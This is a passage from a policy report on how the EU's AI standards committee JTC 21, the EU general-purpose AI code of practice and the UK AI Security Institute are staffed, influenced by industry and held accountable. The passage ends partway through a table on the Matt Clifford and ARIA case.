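| | Corporate Europe Observatory | The committee's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched 14 March 2025 |
| Method | Searches for "JTC21" on LinkedIn, plus other online material | Experts answered questions about themselves |
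| People covered | 143 | No figure in the Commission's account |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% (54 and 24 people) | Less than half, by implication |
| Academia and think tanks | 16% (23 people) | No separate figure |
| Civil society | 9% (13 people) | No separate figure |
| Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together | No comparable figure | More than half |

The Observatory found people who advertised their membership or whose colleagues mentioned it online. It could not confirm every case and acknowledged that the list was incomplete. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200 and the Observatory correctly identified 143 of them, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%, depending on the other 57. The Observatory saw no reason to think that one group reports its membership more often than another.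 But consultants may well advertise a seat on the committee to attract clients, which would inflate their share of the list.

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness ran the questionnaire. A trade unionist leads the group, so it is unlikely to have set out to flatter the industry. The European Commission quoted the result in February 2026 without saying how many people had answered, and the full results are on an internal platform that requires a login. Experts who care about inclusiveness were probably more willing to answer, which would make the result less favourable to the industry.

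Different definitions may explain much of the gap between the two counts. In the Observatory's sample, 65 of the 143 people, or 45%, worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the figure would have passed half, so both counts could fairly describe nearly the same people. Neither count shows who pays for a consultant's work, which is what matters about a consultant.

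In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry still supplied the majority of participants, but thirteen months later it relied on the questionnaire to dispute the claim that industry dominates. The membership may have changed in between, or the Commission may have had no figures the first time.

A headcount of experts is a poor measure of control, because the experts write the drafts but the national bodies vote on them, and the mirror committees whose membership is known have industry majorities. Hours of work would be a better measure of influence over the drafting. According to ETUC's December 2025 edition, the questionnaire asked how much time people gave, so the task group may already have the data to compare the hours of company engineers with those of civil society volunteers.

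### One employer in several delegations

A company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each. The Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei on JTC 21, and two from Amazon. Most European companies appeared to have one representative each. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation have to present their national committee's agreed position, but they also help to form it.

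One long-standing participant described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and make very similar points, before realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert from one country defend a comment by a colleague from the same company in another delegation. Working groups decide by consensus rather than by counting votes, so apparent agreement among several countries can be enough to get a point accepted.

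Consultants make corporate involvement harder to trace. Several sources told the Observatory that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients. At meetings the other experts hear only a speaker's name and country, and the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each person. The code of conduct also restricts what participants can reveal outside the meeting about one another's identity or affiliation.

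The Observatory, which was campaigning for tighter rules, interviewed just over ten people, some anonymously. Nobody has counted how often one employer has coordinated several delegations or how often this changed a standard. The committee's secrecy would make such a count difficult even for a neutral researcher, and there is no official list that a consumer representative could check if they suspected that three delegations shared an employer.

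The Commission replied that standards are highly technical and that the strong presence of industry is a "functional feature". It added in 2026 that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected the Observatory's proposal to apply to the committee the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems, so the committee would lose much of its expertise.

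This is a good argument against excluding companies, but not against naming them, since an engineer can disclose an employer and keep working on the draft. The Commission also objects that the effect of disclosure on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need study. It treats the committee's working papers as commercially sensitive, partly because CEN and CENELEC earn money by selling standards. That might justify keeping drafts confidential, but it is less clear why it would justify withholding a list of names.

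### What the EU pays for

An EU law of 2012 on standardisation gives four kinds of interest a right to take part: small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. One organisation represents each, and the EU pays towards its costs. The European Commission gives these annual averages, which cover standards for all products and not only AI:

| Organisation | Interest | EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
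| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

Funding has allowed some of these groups to do more than attend meetings. An SBS representative convenes the working group that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are some of the most important standards for the Act. ANEC has experts in all five working groups, and ETUC has led the inclusiveness task group since it began in January 2023. ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. Other groups take part without a reserved place, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

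None of the four organisations has a vote. They can submit a formal opinion, which a trade union presentation described in January 2026 as nice to have but with "limited teeth". CEN and CENELEC (2026) published the slides after an event for committee officers. To influence the votes, ETUC would need people in the national bodies, but according to the presentation it does not have 34 experts to send. Its EU grant covers all its standards work and comes to less than €11,000 for each of the 34 countries.

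The Commission found in a 2025 evaluation that EU funding covers most of the four organisations' costs, although they still struggle with long procedures and a lack of specialist skills. The Observatory's interviewees were more critical. One person from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents, while some other participants had worked in standard-setting for twenty years and knew the rules by heart. Many civil society groups also have no access to SC 42, where some of the texts originate. Dornier estimated that also taking part there would double the resources these groups need.

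Yet the academics and campaigners who do take part told the Observatory that they are active in working group debates and have improved the protection of fundamental rights. The Observatory did not trace particular clauses to them, but their claim is plausible because anyone with a well-prepared objection can block consensus in a working group. Their influence is likely to fade once a draft reaches the national bodies.

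*A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, calls for more support of this kind and clearer governance of technical committees. More money would probably help ANEC or ETUC follow more drafts, but they would still have no vote and not know who employs the other experts.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group. In August the Commission answered that it had no documents showing who employed the experts and did not receive the minutes directly. By then the Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint was about how the Commission supervises them.

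The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She put 13 questions to the Commission in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. She found it hard to reconcile these rulings with the Commission's statement to the Observatory that it was not responsible for the standards' content or for how the organisations produced it.

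In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it has a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and described its observers and reviews. But it argued that the court's ruling on public access does not cover drafts, agendas and minutes, because a standard has legal effect only after its reference appears in the Official Journal. At that point the Commission had not published a reference to any standard it had requested for the AI Act.

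The Commission's distinction is a sound reading of what the court decided, but the public is still entitled to read a standard only after the choices in it are final and companies can rely on it. Outsiders can see a draft earlier, during Public Enquiry, but not who proposed which clause or why.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work, but noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might require disclosing minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from CEN and CENELEC.

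Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and a meaningful review of the standards before approval, and notes its efforts to increase civil society participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the procedures more transparent, and attached suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

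The Observatory therefore lost its claim that the Commission had failed in its duties, but the Ombudsman supported its main request. She cannot force the Commission to act on her suggestions. The Commission does not run CEN and CENELEC, but it has some leverage because it issues the requests for standards and helps fund the organisations that write them.

### Faster drafting, and who objected

JTC 21 was supposed to finish the standards by August 2025, a year before the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply. In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. The EU later postponed the requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

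At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials said the main cause of the delay was a shortage of technical expertise. In slides for the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC stressed that building consensus takes time and that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. Both explanations may be right. Broad interest brought in many people, but not necessarily people who could write a testable requirement for an AI system. About 200 people had registered for the Copenhagen meeting, but the group working on datasets was still asking for more contributions.

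CEN and CENELEC's technical boards intervened in autumn 2025. On 30 September they put new projects on hold unless these were directly linked to the Commission's request. In mid-October they adopted two more far-reaching measures, which CEN and CENELEC (2025) called exceptional and temporary:

- A small drafting group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them for information and final comments.
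- If a draft won enough support at Public Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the Formal Vote. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version of the standard.

The law firm CMS reported that the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Its *Speed vs Safety* (2025) also reported that several committee members had warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

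Some of the strongest objections came from the leaders of several AI standards, who wrote to CEN and CENELEC to ask for the normal process back, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that handing the drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the basic principles of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC responded the same day that the decision was meant to deliver the standards on time, as MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports. JTC 21's chair then drew up a plan for carrying out the measures, which was meant to take the experts' concerns into account.

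A small group of specialists can write a more coherent text than 50 people can, and the Act is of little use to companies or the public if nobody knows how to comply with it. But choosing "already-active" experts may favour large companies, because people stay active in JTC 21 when somebody pays for their time. The criterion would also admit the most committed people from ANEC or ETUC. CEN and CENELEC did not name the group's members in their announcement.

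Skipping the Formal Vote also affects participants unequally. National bodies can still vote against a draft at Public Enquiry, but consumer and union organisations can only comment. If the draft passes, under the new procedure their comments cannot change the standard until its second edition. Until then, companies can follow the first edition and, once the Commission has published its reference, benefit from the presumption of conformity.

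The Commission now assesses each requested standard earlier, before Public Enquiry, which may offset some of this loss. By December 2025, it had already sent the cybersecurity draft back for extensive rewriting. But its officials check whether a draft fits the law and the Commission's request, not whether consumers and workers agree with the choices in it.

### How long people serve

A person may chair an ISO committee for up to six years, or up to nine with extensions. A working group convenor may serve any number of terms of up to three years each. CEN and CENELEC also appoint chairs for fixed, extendable terms. Ordinary experts can stay for as long as a national body keeps appointing them.

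These rules restrict the most visible post, the chair, but do little to limit convenors and editors, who have much of the influence. A former chair can also return as an expert and take part in the same debates. Nine years is also a long time in AI. Under ISO's limit, a chair who had started when JTC 21 began in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, could have stayed until 2030.

Limiting the terms of ordinary experts would probably make the imbalance worse. A company with four people on the committee could replace one of them with a colleague, who would inherit the files and contacts. A union or consumer group that had spent years training its only specialist would have to start again. The committee would also lose skilled drafters, already one of its main shortages.

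Limiting the number of people from each employer would more directly address the problem of one company having people in several delegations. The main internet standards body limits the panel that chooses its leaders in this way. Before CEN and CENELEC could set such a limit for JTC 21, they would have to record who employs each expert and, for consultants, who is paying them.

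## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act's rules for frontier models do not yet have a supporting standard, but developers can follow a code of practice instead. Between September 2024 and July 2025, 13 independent experts drafted the code while about 1,000 people commented on successive versions. Unlike on the standards committee, JTC 21, company employees could not write the text, but they had more opportunities than anyone else to discuss it with the experts.

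The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to demonstrate compliance with the Act in another way, as with a standard. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security only for those with systemic risk.

### Who could join and who wrote the text

The European AI Office took applications from 30 July to 25 August 2024. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different conditions for each group of applicants. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil society and rights holders' organisations had to be present in the EU and represent a wider group. Academics and other independent experts with relevant expertise could join from anywhere and took part as individuals. Every organisation had to be in the EU's public register of lobbyists, so the drafters could look up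 who was behind a comment.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September. They could join any of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and developers' internal governance. Participation stayed high, with 427 submissions to an initial public consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The AI Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs from the academics and independent experts who volunteered. They included Yoshua Bengio; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University. The selection criteria were expertise, the ability to run such a process, and independence. Candidates had to declare their direct and indirect interests, and could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. The criteria did not include a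 cooling-off period. According to the call, the AI Office "might" publish the declarations, whereas publication is compulsory for the scientific panel.

Three members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how it was selecting the chairs and how the chairs could produce an adequate code so quickly. The members had received no answer when the Commission announced the names, according to *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (Kroet, 2024).

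The drafters had little time to consider the comments. Comments on the first draft were due on 28 November 2024, and the second draft came out on 19 December. To read all 354 submissions in those three weeks, the drafters would have had to read about 17 a day while also rewriting the text. They were unpaid, and most presumably had other jobs. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the drafters acknowledged that they had mainly added detail and clarifications, and that some passages were unchanged only because they had not got to them yet.

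The Commission hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) to support the process. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, cites insiders who said that these contractors reviewed or summarised written submissions. All three had ties to developers. Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with several large US technology companies, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS. In June 2025, Euronews reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman.

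Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The Observatory presented no evidence that the summaries were slanted. But when 13 people receive hundreds of submissions, whoever summarizes them can affect which arguments the drafters notice. Conflicts of interest could therefore still influence the drafting if only the chairs have to pass a strict independence test.

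The small drafting group's clear advantage was speed. Its chairs had to listen to the participants but did not need their consent. The group finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline, while JTC 21, which had started much earlier, was still far from finished.

### What developers had that others lacked

Developers could attend the same meetings as everyone else and were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The European Commission said it held these workshops because the code is addressed mainly to developers. In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the Commission promised to send high-level minutes to all participants. The Observatory's sources said it did not send them.

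| | Developers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments on each draft | Yes | Yes |
| Working group meetings | Yes | Yes |
| Direct discussion with the chairs | Workshops in each drafting round | One workshop for civil society, after the third draft |

In the working groups, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. According to the Observatory, participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting, though they could react with emojis. Some had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

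Google made the opposite complaint in a meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true of the membership. The Observatory counted nearly 400 approved organisations, and only about 30 companies were reportedly on the list for the developers' workshops, nearly half of them American. But the chairs made the decisions and nobody voted, so numbers mattered less than time with the chairs.

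There was a good reason to hold the workshops. Drafters need to ask developers whether a proposed test is feasible, and developers may speak more freely when their competitors' customers and critics are not listening. But other experts could not challenge a doubtful claim without knowing about it, so the missing minutes were a more serious failing than the workshops.

The chairs arranged a workshop for civil society in the last round, but Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said participants learned there that only minor changes were still possible. Developers seem to have kept their access until the end. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

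### Outside testing, from first draft to final text

The rule on independent testing before release is an example of what the comments could change. This rule also matters to technical bodies generally, because outside testers are one of the few sources of evidence about a model that do not depend entirely on its developer.

| Version | What a developer would have to do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
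| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment | Left open for discussion |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Have qualified outsiders carry out relevant parts of the risk assessment | The developer can show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, and has the expertise to assess it; or it cannot find a qualified assessor |
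| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Obtain independent external risk assessments, including model evaluations | The model counts as "sufficiently safe" under more detailed criteria |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | Have independent external evaluators test the model | The model is "similarly safe" to another, or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers. It also included questions for participants about when outside assessment would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and who should count as an appropriate evaluator. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the proposal went beyond the wording of the AI Act.

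The chairs printed their reasons for the next change beside the new text. Developers had objected that there were still few outside assessors, that the assessments might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could turn into a system of prior approval. Some respondents wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter, mandatory testing. All groups asked for more detail on who would be qualified to carry out the assessments.

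The chairs made concessions to both sides. They limited the duty to certain risks and let a developer rely on its own assessment if a good-faith search found no suitable assessor. To address the worry about prior approval, they made the results due only when the model went on the market and let the developer record its disagreement with the results. But they kept the duty and specified that assessors needed relevant expertise, sufficient independence and enough access to the model. The explanation attributes the objections to developers as a group, so it does not show which companies, or how many, raised them.

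Commentators disagreed about the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the draft as a whole was weaker but made it harder for developers to opt out of external assessment. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal summary, reported that the draft narrowed outside evaluations and added a grace period until November 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made outside assessment the default, whereas the second draft had listed the cases that required it. The change was partly one of presentation, because under both drafts a developer could avoid the assessment by showing that its model was safe enough. Industry bodies still called the requirement "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

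The final rule is in an appendix to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Judging by the two exemptions listed in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, it drops a safeguard from the second draft, which would have required a developer without enough expertise of its own to bring in outsiders even for a model that added no new risk. Under the final rule, a "similarly safe" model is exempt whatever the developer's expertise. The rule's scope has also narrowed, from external risk assessments in the third draft to model evaluations. It is unclear who asked for either change.

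Developers won real concessions on outside testing but not the voluntary rule that some respondents wanted. If the workshops had given developers control of the text, the outside testing requirement would have been an obvious clause to remove.

### Discrimination and copyright

Two other changes look worse for the process. The second draft listed large-scale, illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. In confidential papers to EU governments, Google and Microsoft argued for making assessing it optional. The Observatory obtained both papers and found that the companies had used identical wording. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration".

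Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the AI Act itself gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. This case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than most do, because the statute gives some indication of the public interest, the policy moved away from it, and the companies asked for that move. It is less certain that the companies caused the move, because the Act also ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities. The chairs could have decided on that basis that discrimination, which much simpler systems can also cause, did not belong on the compulsory list.

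Several members of the European Parliament doubted that the drafters were only interpreting the law. In March 2025 they wrote to Virkkunen that making such assessments voluntary was a "dangerous, undemocratic move" (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). Reporters Without Borders left the process because it considered industry's influence "exorbitant" (De La Feld, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, 2025). Other groups stayed because they feared the code would become even weaker without them.

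Rights holders had a similar experience with copyright. Earlier drafts called for developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft argued that the copyright measures reversed the burden of proof. The third draft called only for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. The chairs of the copyright section responded in the European Commission's *Commitments by Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that they had kept the core of the earlier drafts in a simpler and clearer form. Their claim is hard to accept for this measure, because making an effort to obtain information is a weaker duty than carrying out a check. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

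Among developers, Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach", while Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* welcomed many of the third draft's changes on systemic risk. Euronews reported in April 2025 that the US government had also opposed the code in a letter to the Commission.

### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board confirmed in August 2025 that the code was adequate, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's list of signatories, quoted by AI for Less Suffering, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a page by participants in the drafting, records that Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet its obligations under the Act.

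Developers probably gained more influence from the need for their signatures than from the workshops. One civil society participant told the Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign it, so the drafters wanted to offer the companies enough to secure their support. Equal speaking time would not have given consumer groups and writers the same influence, because the code could still work if they walked out, as Reporters Without Borders did.

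Some politicians who had criticized the code nevertheless found the final text strong enough. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead the European Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed it as a first step in managing the risks of powerful models, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025).

### Keeping the code up to date

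The AI Office and the AI Board are responsible for reviewing the code, and the Office can start an update when the technology or the risks change. Under the third draft, an update would apply only to signatories that signed it. If that is still the case, a company can avoid a stricter version by staying with the old one, though the Office could then question whether the old one is still adequate.

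The 13 drafters had no continuing role under the original call, which described their work only up to the final plenary. The AI Office still has access to some of their knowledge because Bengio now sits on the scientific panel and the office's staff followed the drafting throughout, but both staff and panel members may leave.

Written reasons would last longer. The second draft's explanations are a good model because they set out the objections to a clause and the chairs' answers. The final chapter opens with general principles, which are less help to an official who needs to know why a particular exemption exists. For example, when there were few outside assessors, the chairs introduced an exemption for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator. It should become unnecessary as the field grows, but an official who had read only the final text might treat it as a permanent concession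 and leave it in place.

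## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute employs its experts, whereas the members of the EU's scientific panel and the drafters of its code of practice had other jobs and did much of the work unpaid. The British government launched the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models before and after release, research ways to make them safer, and advise ministers, but they cannot order a developer to hand over a model or delay its release.

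The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments needed their own technical expertise, and that a better understanding of the models would then inform regulation. In-house expertise gives some protection against information capture, because officials can test models themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. But the institute recruits from the same small pool of people as the developers, and it needs the developers' permission to test unreleased models.

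### Hiring people who know the models

The institute had a little over 30 technical researchers just before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. Its US counterpart has a smaller budget. At most about a third of the technical staff in June 2026 could have worked there for more than two years. Most had probably arrived with fairly recent knowledge of frontier models, but few could remember the institute's first dealings with each developer.

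Two of its leaders at that time had worked for companies whose models the institute tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team and was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, who now also sits on the EU's scientific panel.

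To compete for such people, the institute pays technical specialists outside the government's normal scale for digital and data staff. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its job advertisement *Expression of Interest*. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance", and the employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base only.

| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution (approximate) |
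|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

At the top level, the allowance nearly doubles the base. The employer's pension contribution is calculated on the base alone, so promotion from level 6 to level 7 leaves it unchanged. If the same rate applied to the whole salary, the contribution at level 7 would be about £42,000.

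Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite offering less than the private sector. Developers still pay more and can also offer shares, which the civil service cannot.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he expected to have much more influence on safety there than in a company's safety team, and that all but one of the people he consulted agreed. Money had little to do with his decision. He had also been uneasy that safety work inside a developer speeds up AI progress as well as making it safer. The essay is a recruitment piece, but it suggests that people who leave developers for the institute may be more worried about the pace of development than those who stay. Irving also thought that most people at AI companies "mean well" and blamed market pressure for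 the lack of caution. A tester with this outlook might look hard for errors in a developer's evidence but be slow to suspect the company of hiding some of it.

The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsors their visas. Some posts need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, or ten for the highest clearance. A newly arrived researcher from an American developer might therefore have to wait before working on the most sensitive subjects.

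### Changes at the top

In June 2026 the institute listed an interim director, a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and a research director. At least three of them had left those posts by November. Henry de Zoete was director by late September. Leung stepped back from both of her full-time jobs at the end of that month for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page now describes Irving as a former chief scientist. He joined in April 2024 and held the post for a little over two years, about as long as one term on the EU's scientific panel.

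Leaders may not be typical of the staff, but if the average specialist stayed for two and a half years, an institute with 100 of them would have to recruit 40 a year to stay the same size. Unlike a body with term limits, the institute does not control who leaves or when. A part-time post like Leung's lets it keep some of a leader's experience.

The careers page also mentions secondments and consulting contracts, but not how many people have them. Someone on secondment works temporarily for the institute while still employed by another organisation. If that organisation were a developer, the person might later return to a company whose model they had tested.

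### Access by permission

Developers voluntarily let the institute test unreleased models, and in return the testers report weaknesses that developers can fix before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute also gets a privileged view of how companies develop their models and helps them with safety decisions.

The AI Security Institute has expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind under a new research agreement. Such agreements can give the institute's researchers material they could not get elsewhere, but they make the developer a partner as well as a subject of testing. If relations broke down after a critical finding, the institute could lose a research project along with early access to the next model.

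In September 2026 the institute lost some of its access for a different reason. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported a senior official's explanation that the US government wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

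On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared.

The institute can test a model without anyone's permission if the model's weights are open for download. It recently tested the cyber abilities of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months the institute had found through most of 2025. Ministers can use such tests to see how quickly dangerous abilities are spreading, but the tests come after release, when it is too late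 to fix the downloaded copies.

Members of Parliament have also struggled to get information from a developer. In October 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with some passages blacked out in the public version. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused, arguing that publishing the missing passages could help other developers move faster. On 4 December Byrne asked to see the full report in confidence and gave the company a week to reply (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic's argument is a serious reason not to publish the passages, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a committee that would not publish them either.

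### The rules on outside interests and later jobs

The institute's specialists can expect job offers from the companies they test. Researchers have studied whether the prospect of such offers makes officials elsewhere more lenient. The institute's direct employees are civil servants, so they are subject to the general civil service rules, which require them to declare shares whose value they could increase through their official work and to stay out of decisions that could affect their own investments.

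In 2025, the rules on later jobs covered senior officials for two years after they left and most others for one. Someone who had dealt officially with a future employer, or had seen confidential information about its competitors, generally had to apply for approval first. For most staff, their own department decided and could impose a waiting period or conditions such as a ban on lobbying. Most staff faced no automatic waiting period.

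A tester who examined an unreleased OpenAI model and then accepted a job at Anthropic would probably have to apply for permission. A six-month wait could protect OpenAI's secrets quite well, because the model might be public by then. It would do less to reduce the tester's incentive to please Anthropic while still working for the government.

Former ministers had to seek advice on jobs they took within two years of leaving office. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as Prime Minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the job. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic specifically, rather than the whole sector. This check can catch a favour to one company, but it is less useful when the sector has only a handful of leading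 developers, because almost any decision about AI helps or hurts each of them.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Part-time chairs of public bodies come under a separate code of conduct, and a case in September 2026 tested how well it works. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who had written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money. On 2 September it became public that Anthropic had appointed him managing director of international affairs, a job that involves dealing with governments outside North America, including the British one. He planned to keep the ARIA post.

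Officials had known of the plan since 31 July and had approved it in August, on condition that Clifford recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Two days after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. She argued in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that the two roles created a clear conflict of interest, because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign.

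Matt Clifford said he resigned as ARIA's chair because he did not want his Anthropic job to distract from ARIA's work. According to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026), the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Onwurah thought questions remained after the resignation. The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to her on 18 September.

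| Onwurah's question | McDonald's reply (2026) |
|---|---|
| What assessment did officials make before agreeing that Clifford could stay? | They assessed whether safeguards could deal with actual and perceived conflicts, and agreed a set of safeguards with the department's top official in August. |
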